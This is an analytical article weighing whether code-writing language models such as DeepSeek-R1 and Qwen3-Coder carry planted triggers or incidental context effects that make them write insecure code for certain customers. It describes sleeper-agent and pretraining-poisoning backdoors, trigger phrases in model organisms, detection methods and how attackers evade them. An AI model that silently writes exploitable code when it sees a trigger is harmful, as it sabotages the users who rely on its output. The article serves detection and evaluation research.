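# Telling planted triggers from general capability loss in language models that write code

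## What has to be told apart, and the five proposed signs

Researchers have reported that some large language models write less secure code when the prompt names certain groups, places or employers, even though these details have no bearing on the task. The cause is in dispute. Somebody may have planted the weakness, or it may be a side effect of other training, a general loss of skill or a measurement error.

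CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) illustrates the pattern. The American security company asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, for code to handle PayPal payments. The model wrote secure code when the request named no customer. When the researchers added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, read users' data by an insecure method and produced invalid PHP (a common language for websites). In a larger set of prompts, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

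### Terms

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore run the model themselves, without the filters a company may add to its own app. Open weights do not imply open training data, which many developers keep private.

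Developers set the weights by training the model on very large amounts of text. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as additional training that adapts the model to a specific task or makes it more useful in general. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to remove harmful behaviour.

A model's input is called its prompt, and it often includes a system prompt, a standing instruction that a company places before the user's request and that the user may never see. CrowdStrike described the customer in the system prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was generating code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and kept the coding task the same.

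A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over the program. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that numbers the types of flaw. MITRE's *CWE-89* covers SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command without neutralising the special characters in it, so the visitor can add their own commands. Whether a listed weakness becomes a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program. Code is correct but exploitable if it passes its functional tests but a working attack succeeds against it.

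A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model from its usual behaviour to another. It is a planted trigger, or backdoor, if someone put it there on purpose through the training data or the weights, and an incidental trigger if the model learned it unintentionally from ordinary training. In computer security, "backdoor" also has an older meaning, a secret way into a finished program. The two meanings are easy to confuse here, but a model with a planted trigger could write code that contains only ordinary mistakes and no secret way in.

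### Dependence on context, and intent

Whether a weakness depends on context is a separate question from whether anyone intended it, but discussions of these models often confuse the two. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government user. It states that "we do not have proof" that the flaws are intentional, though elsewhere it uses the word "tradecraft", which implies deliberate action. Fox News covered the study under a headline about "sleeper agent" fears. In this field, a sleeper agent is a model with a planted trigger, so the headline implies intent, which the study does not establish.

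Since either question can have either answer, there are four combinations.

A weakness can be deliberate and appear only under certain conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests a wrong answer. They are right about 88% of the time on ordinary prompts, but when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", they almost always repeat the user's wrong suggestion. Their behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal the phrase. Khilar built them to try out a detection method. Such models are called model organisms because researchers deliberately train them to have a known fault, so that they can check their tests for it.

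It can also be conditional without anyone intending it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found triggers across several tasks in several code models given standard training on clean data. In one example, they used CodeBERT to search for code. For the query "Read credentials from file", an insecure snippet with a secret written into it ranked sixth. Renaming one variable in the snippet from "path" to "filename" moved it up to second. The researchers trace such triggers partly to bias in the training data, where certain names happen to occur alongside certain answers. Models that generate code are also sensitive to wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that small edits to a prompt, such as changing its opening clause or leaving out a qualifier, were associated with higher rates of insecure code in open-weight models. Some of those edits also removed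 information about the task, so they don't test the effect of irrelevant wording alone.

A deliberate weakness doesn't have to depend on a trigger. Someone could alter an open-weight model so that it writes weak code for everybody, then upload it under a familiar name. Searching for a trigger phrase would find nothing, because the model has none. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) calls such attacks "triggerless" and notes that detectors often miss them.

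The most common weakness is presumably neither conditional nor intended. DeepSeek-R1 gave vulnerable answers to 19% of prompts that had no sensitive words in them. Every model makes some mistakes, because programming is hard and the public code models learn from is full of flaws. Training for one purpose can also make a model worse at everything else. This is diffuse capability loss, a broad fall in output quality that favours no particular kind of error. A phrase in the prompt might temporarily cause the same sort of fall, which would explain the invalid PHP in the Tibetan example at least as well as sabotage does.

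The DeepSeek findings may be a mixture. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. The model could have learned negative associations during that training with names such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's north-west, and those associations could then have affected the code it wrote. The proposed mechanism is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more broadly. CrowdStrike offers this only as a possibility, and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

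On that account, the political training was deliberate but its effect on code was unintended. Whether the trigger was planted therefore depends on whether anyone intended the insecure code. If a company meant its model to treat a name as sensitive but nobody meant the code to be insecure, the trigger is incidental. A developer who noticed the effect and released the model anyway could be accused of negligence, but would not have planted the trigger.

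### The context effect

The size of a conditional weakness is the rate of vulnerable code with a given phrase in the prompt, minus the rate with a matched neutral phrase. In symbols, with *V* for the share of answers that contain a vulnerability, *c* for the phrase under test and *n* for the neutral phrase:

*E(c) = V(c) − V(n)*

In an invented example, testers collect 1,000 answers to prompts that mention "a bank in Ruritania" and find vulnerabilities in 290 of them. They collect another 1,000 for "a bank in Denmark" and find vulnerabilities in 220. The context effect is 0.29 − 0.22 = 0.07, or seven percentage points. This is also a relative increase of about 32% (0.07 / 0.22), and headlines usually report the larger figure.

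The baseline has to be matched because other differences between prompts can also change the rate of vulnerable code. Suppose that prompts naming no customer give vulnerable code 20% of the time. Naming the Ruritanian bank appears to raise that rate by nine points, but naming the Danish bank also raises it by two, so two of the nine points are not due to Ruritania. Neutral phrases in the Booz Allen tests included a local restaurant and a football fan club, which differ from a federal agency in much more than nationality.

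The number of answers also matters, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the invented result is about four points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 200 answers for each phrase, the margin would be more than eight points, and a gap of seven could easily be noise.

A weakness that is the same for every prompt raises both rates equally, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A context effect above zero, if real, therefore shows that the weakness depends on the prompt, but not whether anyone intended it.

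### Why the weights do not settle intent

A model's weights result from its training but don't record why it was trained that way. If a saboteur and a careless engineer trained the same model in the same way on the same data, they would end up with the same weights. Someone who understood those weights perfectly could tell that the word "Tibet" leads to worse code, but not whether anybody wanted that.

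Finding the trigger is difficult. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a strict standard of concealment, under which no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell a backdoored model from a normally trained one, even with access to all the weights. Khilar, reviewing this line of work, notes that its proofs cover particular kinds of network and assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. For an attacker who can only fine-tune the model on doctored data, Khilar cites a contrary argument that an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct whatever such training can install.

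Khilar's own experiments give that argument some support. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The resulting ranking of tokens is nearly useless on its own, because two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out only in the suspect. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was a piece of the real trigger.

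The method has serious limits for this purpose. An attacker who knows about it can defeat it. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it. It also needs a trusted model for comparison, which may not exist if the suspect is the company that originally trained the model. Khilar's main models are also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, with a few hundred million weights compared with 671 billion.

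Chen and colleagues found differences between planted and incidental triggers. In their tests on defect detection, planted triggers worked close to 100% of the time and incidental ones less often. Inside CodeBERT, inputs with a planted trigger formed separate clusters, while inputs with an incidental one stayed mixed with ordinary inputs. This is encouraging, but the planted triggers were very strong. A trigger that raised the rate of vulnerable code by only a few percentage points might not stand out.

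Direct evidence of intent would have to come from the training data, internal documents, or someone who was there. Outsiders seldom have any of these. They can compare the digital fingerprint of a downloaded model with that of the original, as *Can Open Be Too Open?* recommends. This check only detects tampering by a third party, because the fingerprints still match if the developer planted the trigger.

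### The five signs

Outsiders can observe only a model's behaviour, which is indirect evidence of a planted trigger. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) points out that planted triggers look the same from the outside as a familiar accident of training, in which a model ties an answer to a superficial feature of the input. For example, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they meet a word like "nobody" or "never". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) makes the wider claim that most types of planted trigger have counterparts in models that no one has tampered with. A bad response to a particular phrase is therefore evidence of planting only if planting would make it more likely than the innocent explanations would.

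Five signs are candidates:

1. Trigger specificity. The effect appears with one name and is absent with close neighbours, such as another ethnic group or a bank in the next country. A saboteur has a target, and has good reason to leave the model normal for everyone else so that nobody notices.

2. Stability under paraphrase. The effect persists when testers describe the same customer in other words. A quirk tied to one string of letters would disappear, whereas someone aiming at a customer would want every description of that customer to work.

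3. Consistent classes of flaw. The additional vulnerabilities keep falling under the same few CWE numbers. Ordinary mistakes might scatter across many types, but a person who plants a flaw has to decide which one.

4. Exploitability. The code is correct but exploitable. Sabotage pays only if the customer accepts the program and runs it, and a program that crashes at once is no use to an attacker.

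5. Survival through further training. The effect is still there after safety fine-tuning or other additional training. A saboteur would want it to last, and some sleeper-agent models have kept their triggers through safety fine-tuning in experiments.

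## Two studies of context-dependent insecure code, and the doubt that the effect is real

The five signs are useful only if the effect is real. Most of the public evidence for it comes from two companies. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 with a large number of phrases, and Booz Allen tested five newer models with fewer phrases. Two researchers have since tried and failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, and neither company has published the models' individual answers behind its figures.

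### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access, web development and cryptography. The researchers added a description of the customer to the system prompt. It could name a type of organisation or setting (such as an industrial control system, meaning the computers that run a factory or power station), a place or group (as in "run by Uyghurs"), or both.

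The researchers used 121 descriptions, including an empty one. CrowdStrike doesn't explain this number, but its list of phrases is consistent with 13 named organisations on their own plus every combination of 12 general settings and nine places or groups, with "none" as an option in both lists (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). The researchers sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model, or 250 for each description. They ran the open-weight model, not DeepSeek's app.

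A second language model, the judge, scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

CrowdStrike calls the rise from the 19% baseline to 27.2% for the Tibetan control system "almost 50%", but the relative increase is 43%. The company also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but gives no rates. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with two Western models at baseline only, so readers can't tell whether the same phrases would affect those models too.

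DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. This is the study's most reliable finding, because refusals are easy to recognise and the gap is very large. It shows that the model treats the name as sensitive, but not that it writes worse code for the group.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete web application, with several sensitive phrases in the prompt, including a reference to Uyghurs. The application worked, but anyone could open its administration panel without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, the model protected stored passwords badly or not at all. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of runs or any scores for the fan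 club site, so the comparison illustrates the claim but adds little statistical support.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen ran its tests in May 2026. Of its eight tasks, four were to write a new program, three were to change an existing one, and one was to audit the security of a program with ten deliberate flaws. The researchers used 27 versions of the system prompt. One described no customer, while others described customers such as a US federal agency or a Uyghur human rights group. The researchers ran some tests up to 15 times. They tested in English and Mandarin, but the published findings cover only English.

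Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* described three scoring methods: static analysis (software that examines code without running it), review by a language model, and searches for suspicious patterns of text. The table gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the user appeared to work for the US government. It also gives the refusal rates that Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists for government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

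| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen's headline count of three out of four Chinese models is weak evidence, because four coin tosses give three or more heads 31% of the time. A change of 5% is also small for a measure that varies from run to run. Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. The claim therefore depends mostly on the result for Qwen3-Coder.

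The 130% is hard to interpret. It is a relative change in an "aggregate vulnerability score", so it can't be compared directly with CrowdStrike's percentages of vulnerable answers. Booz Allen doesn't explain how it calculated the score or whether it allowed for the length of the programs, which matters because it said in the webinar that Claude wrote much more code for a federal customer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines with 10 flaws for one customer and 1,500 lines with 12 flaws for another. The second program has 20% more flaws but 20% fewer per line.

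Booz Allen also doesn't say how many runs the 130% is based on. The main report refers to "more than 2,800 trials", while the technical appendix gives a total of 3,389 runs. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of those for vulnerabilities. Eight tasks, 27 phrases, two languages and five models make 2,160 combinations, so on average there was less than one scored run for every two combinations. The researchers repeated what they call key tests more often, so the important comparisons may have had more data. But the example prompt beside the 130% figure asks for an internal administration console, and the whole result may come from that one task.

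The number of runs could determine whether the result is meaningful. Suppose Qwen3-Coder normally makes one serious mistake per program, but 2.3 per program when the customer is a federal agency. With five programs for each customer, the totals would be about five and 12 mistakes, a difference that could easily be chance. With 15 programs each, the totals would be about 15 and 34, which would be hard to dismiss as chance unless a few very bad programs contained most of the mistakes.

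The choice of baseline is another weakness. Booz Allen tested four neutral customers, but it compared the federal agency with a prompt that named no customer. Some of its experiments used longer descriptions of the user, which differ in more than nationality. The American engineer works under rigorous security review and must meet named standards, while the neutral engineer gets no security guidance. The appendix labels the 130% chart as a test of the short federal-agency phrase, which would avoid this problem, but the chart's title refers to a "persona", the company's word for the longer descriptions. If the longer version was used, Claude may have improved only because it followed the security instructions, and Qwen3-Coder's decline would be more surprising.

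Booz Allen's accounts of the refusals also conflict. To check whether models objected to military work in general, the researchers wrote requests about China and matching ones about Russia. According to the appendix, every model from a Chinese company refused the requests about China and accepted the ones about Russia "in all cases". Yet the chart in the same document shows DeepSeek V4-Pro refusing only 8% of the China-related tasks on average. The models differed in how often they refused, so the appendix overstates how uniform the pattern was.

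The company is more careful about causes. It acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, and it said in the webinar that the root cause was undetermined and that it was not alleging a nefarious reason.

### How much could be chance

CrowdStrike's main result is easier to check, because 27.2% is exactly 68 of the 250 answers for one description. The 19% baseline corresponds to 47 or 48 of 250. With 48, the difference is 20 answers, or eight percentage points. The usual test for two proportions divides this difference by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance:

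*z = (0.272 − 0.192) / √(0.232 × 0.768 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.1*

Here 0.232 is the share of vulnerable answers in both samples combined. A *z* of 2.1 gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, which means that if the phrase made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

A p-value of 0.03 would normally count as statistically significant, but CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. If none of them had any effect, chance would produce about four gaps this large, and about two of those would be increases. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. That lowers the threshold to 0.0004, and 0.03 is far above it.

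CrowdStrike might have calculated its baseline from more than 250 answers. If it used every description without a place or group, there would be about 6,250 answers, *z* would rise to about 3.2 and *p* would fall to about 0.001. That *p* is still above the corrected threshold, though the Bonferroni correction is strict. The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had chosen the Tibetan control system as their test case before seeing the results, but they don't say they did.

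A better-matched baseline weakens the result further. CrowdStrike gave some earlier figures to the Washington Post in September 2025. A TechSpot article by midian182, *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, quotes a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group mentioned, which is exactly 57 of 250. Adding Tibet would then account for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, with *z* at about 1.1 and *p* at about 0.26. This comparison is tentative because the two figures appeared two months apart and may come from different runs. However, it isolates the effect of context better, since both prompts mention a control system and only one mentions Tibet.

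These calculations treat the 250 answers as independent, but they are five answers to each of 50 tasks. CrowdStrike's published totals don't show whether the extra 20 vulnerable answers came from four tasks that went from always secure to always vulnerable, or from 20 tasks that each gave one more vulnerable answer. If four tasks changed, the phrase would clearly matter for those tasks, but they would be a poor basis for predicting its effect on others. If 20 tasks changed, the effect would be small on each but would probably extend to new ones.

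Repeating the same tasks can't show how the model behaves on different ones, but too few runs can make sampling noise look like a real effect. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that measures how surrounding code affects the security of generated code, uses three runs per task and warns that the differences between runs include sampling noise. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar problem with small prompt sets in a closely related subject, censorship. It tested 46 models by comparing China-sensitive prompts with similar Western ones. Eight models appeared to censor the Western subjects more when there were eight prompts of each kind, but that pattern disappeared with 32 of each. The remaining censorship was of Chinese subjects, mainly by models from Chinese companies.

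CrowdStrike may have much stronger evidence than it published. If its design was the one its list of phrases implies, 12 descriptions mention Tibet, giving 3,000 answers that the researchers could compare with 3,000 for the same 12 settings without a place. The margin of error would then be about two points, and they would need to correct for only eight comparisons, one for each place or group. A consistent four-point effect would stand out clearly. CrowdStrike's statement that mentions of Tibet had a significant effect may well be based on such pooled data. An average over 12 settings could hide a large effect in one and none in the others, and all the answers would still come from the same 50 tasks. But pooling would address the objection about 120 comparisons better than any argument over the 27.2%.

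Booz Allen's software also looked for early signs of an effect and then added runs "to make sure that there's statistical significance". The extra runs help if the researchers analyse them separately. If they combine old and new runs and stop when the result looks significant, they will get too many false positives. For example, checking after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first *p* below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Booz Allen doesn't say which method it used.

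### Errors by the judge

An unreliable judge doesn't necessarily create a false effect. Let *s* be the share of vulnerable answers that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of secure answers that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of vulnerable code is *V*, the judge reports *sV + f(1 − V)*. When *s* and *f* are the same for both phrases, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

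*measured effect = (s − f) × true effect*

Errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller. CrowdStrike's accuracy figure implies that the judge misjudged eight of the 85 answers. If half of those errors were misses and half were false alarms, *s* would be about 0.89 and *f* about 0.08, so a measured effect of eight points would correspond to a true effect of about ten.

The measured effect could be false if the judge makes more errors for some customers than for others. If it wrongly flagged 8% of secure programs as insecure in general but 18% of those that mention Tibet, this alone would raise the reported rate by more than eight points, as much as the whole effect, because most programs are secure. The code can identify the customer even if the judge isn't given the system prompt. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, titled its application for Uyghurs "Uyghurs Unchained".

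Language models are prone to this sort of error. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether irrelevant wording changes their verdicts on code. With neutral wording, Meta's Llama 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ programs, but it also flagged 91% of safe ones. When the researchers framed the code positively, it flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and 57% of the safe ones. CrowdStrike's judge was far more accurate, but the company checked 85 answers across 121 descriptions, fewer than one per description, so its check couldn't have found a bias towards particular customers.

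The check's scores also imply a higher rate of vulnerable code than the rates published for DeepSeek-R1, which are 19% and 27.2%. An accuracy of 91% and an F1 of 0.89 are only possible if the analyst marked between 31 and 42 of the 85 answers as vulnerable, or at least 36%. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the analyst may have counted milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't certain that the 91% applies to DeepSeek-R1's answers judged by the standard used for the main results.

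Testers can avoid most of this by attacking the finished program. *A.S.E 2.0* builds each program, runs its functional tests and then tries a known exploit, a working attack on a particular flaw. The customer's name can't influence the outcome of an attack, but this method only finds flaws that somebody has written an exploit for.

### The bias from refusals

A refusal contains no code to score, so researchers usually leave it out. Leaving out refusals can create a context effect even if the phrase never changes any code.

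Suppose a model writes vulnerable programs for 20 of 100 requests. When the same requests name Falun Gong as the customer, it refuses 45 and answers the other 55 exactly as before. If the refusals are spread evenly, about 11 of the 55 remaining programs are vulnerable, and the rate is still 20%. If the model refuses only requests it would have answered securely, all 20 vulnerable programs remain and the rate rises to 36%. If the refusals include all 20 requests that would have produced vulnerable code, the rate falls to zero.

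How refusals are counted could make a large difference to CrowdStrike's September figures. For projects linked to the Islamic State militant group, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw rate of 42.1% and a refusal rate of 61%. Only 39% of these requests produced any code, so the 42.1% must exclude refusals. About 16% of all the requests led to flawed code, which is less than the 22.8% for control systems with no group mentioned.

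In principle, then, refusals could explain the entire increase. They would have to be very uneven, though. Starting from 57 flawed and 193 secure programs, the model would have to refuse about 70% of the requests that would have led to secure code but only about 28% of the others. That is possible if, for example, it tends to refuse the easier tasks, but nothing published suggests that it does. A real decline in quality is at least as plausible an explanation for a gap this large. (These sums assume that the 61% applies to the same prompts as the 42.1%, and that the September test also had 250 answers per description.)

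The problem could be worse in Booz Allen's study, which scored only 30% of its runs. The company attributes the missing scores to refusals, but the average refusal rate across the five models was about 35% even on the politically sensitive tasks, which is too low to explain why 70% of all runs have no score. Much of the rest may come from the audits and the requests designed to provoke refusals, since not all of them asked for a program. Outsiders don't know whether the scored answers for the federal agency and for the neutral user covered the same tasks.

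A fair comparison would use only tasks that the model answered for both customers, and would also report the refusals. This would prevent a change in the mix of tasks from being mistaken for a change in the code. It would still miss differences within a task, because a model may refuse a task on one run and answer it on the next.

### The failed replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe four attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They did the work at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In each attempt to measure vulnerabilities, they compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent trigger phrases with a control phrase.

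They first copied CrowdStrike's approach, with 20 tasks, five runs each and a language model scoring the answers from 1 to 5, and found no noticeable difference between the phrases. They then replaced the scale with simple questions about particular flaws, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, and again saw no difference. They also tried 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that CrowdStrike had helped to create. This time a static analysis tool did the scoring, which removed the language model judge as a source of error, and they still found no difference.

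The remaining attempt tested general programming ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt also described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

The three null results on security strengthen the sceptical case considerably, particularly because one of them didn't depend on a language model's judgement. But the tests were small. With 100 answers per phrase and a true rise from 19% to 27.2%, a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the effect only about 28% of the time. If each phrase had all 282 CyberSecEval samples and the rates were similar, the chance would be about 64%. It would not be very surprising if both tests missed a real effect.

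The rates were not similar, however. In the first attempt, Kroiz and Singh's judge found 85% of the answers vulnerable with no trigger phrase, which left little room for a phrase to raise the rate. The same relative increase in odds would raise 85% only to about 90%, and a test with 100 answers per phrase would detect that increase about one time in five.

It isn't clear why the baselines were so far apart. Kroiz and Singh counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable, and CrowdStrike doesn't publish its cut-off. Kroiz and Singh say that they have no background in security and may have written poor tasks or instructions for the judge. One reader suspected false alarms, but another looked through the answers the pair had published and agreed that the code was "wildly insecure".

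Other research has found high baselines too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools and found that at least 73% of each tool's programs were vulnerable. *Poster* (2026) reports rates above 56% for eight models, rising to 66% on average when the requirements were ambiguous. Both studies chose tasks to expose security problems. CrowdStrike's 19% and the replication's 85% may therefore depend more on the tasks and the scoring than on DeepSeek-R1.

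Where the model runs may also matter, because different hosts can give different results for nominally the same model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on China-sensitive questions. One differed consistently from a group of mostly Western models, while the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. CrowdStrike tested the open-weight model directly, so a replication that uses a host where the model is less sensitive to these subjects could fail even if the original result was correct.

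### Selective reporting and commercial interest

Tom Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suggests that CrowdStrike may be "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He notes that it gave an exact rate for the Tibetan control system, 27.2%, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. He assumes that those rates were lower. If so, 27.2% exaggerates the typical effect, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. The earlier rate for the Islamic State was higher, at 42.1%, but 27.2% could still be the highest for a subject sensitive in China.

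Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen had published too little evidence to verify its study's causal claims or extend them to Chinese models as a class. He also called the study's prompts unnatural, since a government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI.

The first criticism, about missing data, is more serious than the second, about unnatural prompts. An unnatural prompt can still reveal a real effect, so the second criticism is mainly about how often the effect would matter in practice. Booz Allen gave two replies, neither of which addresses the missing data. It first said that adding specific context is a best practice in security testing. Its researchers later argued in the webinar that ordinary developers often mention the customer, especially at start-ups that hope to sell to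 the government.

Both companies could also benefit from their findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article ends with an invitation to try them. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, and it recommends that the government ban the Chinese models it tested. It also promoted the study to investors. In a press release, Booz Allen (2026) said that three Chinese models wrote "significantly more vulnerable code" for a US government user, although the increase for DeepSeek V4-Pro was only 5%.

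A commercial interest is a reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Both companies also made statements that weaken the more alarming interpretation. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train its model to write insecure code, and Booz Allen reported that a Chinese model performed best.

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at the American think tank RAND, told Fox News that Booz Allen's work "seems like a credible study" and that its overall findings didn't surprise him. He doubts that anyone planted the triggers, and thinks the difference in security is probably small in practice. He also had a better answer to the complaint that the prompts were unnatural. Coding assistants increasingly read a customer's existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file can name the company or agency that owns it, so the model would learn who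 the customer was without being told.

There is independent evidence that models respond to this kind of context, at least in their political answers. Anthony Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that some models gave answers more favourable to China when the system prompt placed them in a company in mainland China than in one in the United States. A customer's identity could plausibly affect the code that models write as well, though Ozerov didn't test that.

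### A later test with working attacks

The most informative later test came from Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models. Ben Luria (2026) describes it in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*. The researchers repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with about 30 billion weights for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. They changed only the customer, and collected 190 applications for each one. They then attacked every application that ran, using exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

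An application for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. An application for a Hong Kong democracy group was 28% more likely to let any user read other users' secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, applications for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

This design avoids several of the earlier problems. It uses a working attack instead of a judge, and the two contractors differ only in nationality, so the baseline is well matched. But all the increases are relative, and their statistical strength depends on the underlying rates. With 190 applications on each side, a rise from 30% to 36% could easily be chance, while a rise from 70% to 83% would be hard to explain that way. The three main results also use two different measures of failure and more than one comparison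 group, which leaves some room for the selective reporting that Uren suspected. Because every application came from one task, the experiment can't show how the model behaves on others.

Hirundo has an interest in the outcome because it sells the remedy. But two companies using different methods have reported that Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American government or defence customers. The evidence for a real effect is better for Qwen3-Coder than for DeepSeek-R1, since the only published attempt to replicate the DeepSeek-R1 result failed.

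The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security shortcomings and censorship, and concludes that the models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its main findings compare different models and don't include any test of whether the same model writes worse code for some customers than for others. No government appears to have published such a test by December 2026.

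## The case that a trigger was planted

Nobody has published direct evidence that a developer, a government or an outsider planted a trigger in the models that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen tested. The case for taking sabotage seriously is indirect. Researchers have built models with such triggers, inspecting the weights can miss them, and even a small increase in flaws could help an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion.

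### Why sabotage is credible

In the best-known demonstration, the sleeper-agent experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger looks like harmless context, so the model can pass standard safety evaluations. A customer's name in a system prompt would look just as harmless.

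A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted the trigger during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. The trigger still worked after normal post-training (the later phases, including fine-tuning) in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger, the models produced the harmful output at most 0.06% of the time. Their average benchmark score after pretraining was within one point of a clean model's, so a test of general skill wouldn't have exposed them.

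Tools for finding triggers are improving, but they work best on triggers unlike the one suspected here. A Microsoft scanner tries to recover doctored examples that the model has memorised, then searches them for shared text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But each of those triggers produced a fixed output, and the models had at most 14 billion weights. A trigger that makes a few more programs in every hundred insecure has no fixed output to search for.

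*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, tested on a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. A similar result for DeepSeek-R1 would be hard to interpret, since phrases about Tibet or Falun Gong could rank highest just because the model's political training makes it treat those subjects differently.

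A small effect could still be worth planting. If a trigger raised the rate of vulnerable code by five percentage points for customers who together used the model to write 100,000 programs, about 5,000 more of those programs would be vulnerable. Yet an investigator who examined any one of them would find an ordinary mistake. The planter would still have to find out which programs were vulnerable, and other attackers could exploit them too.

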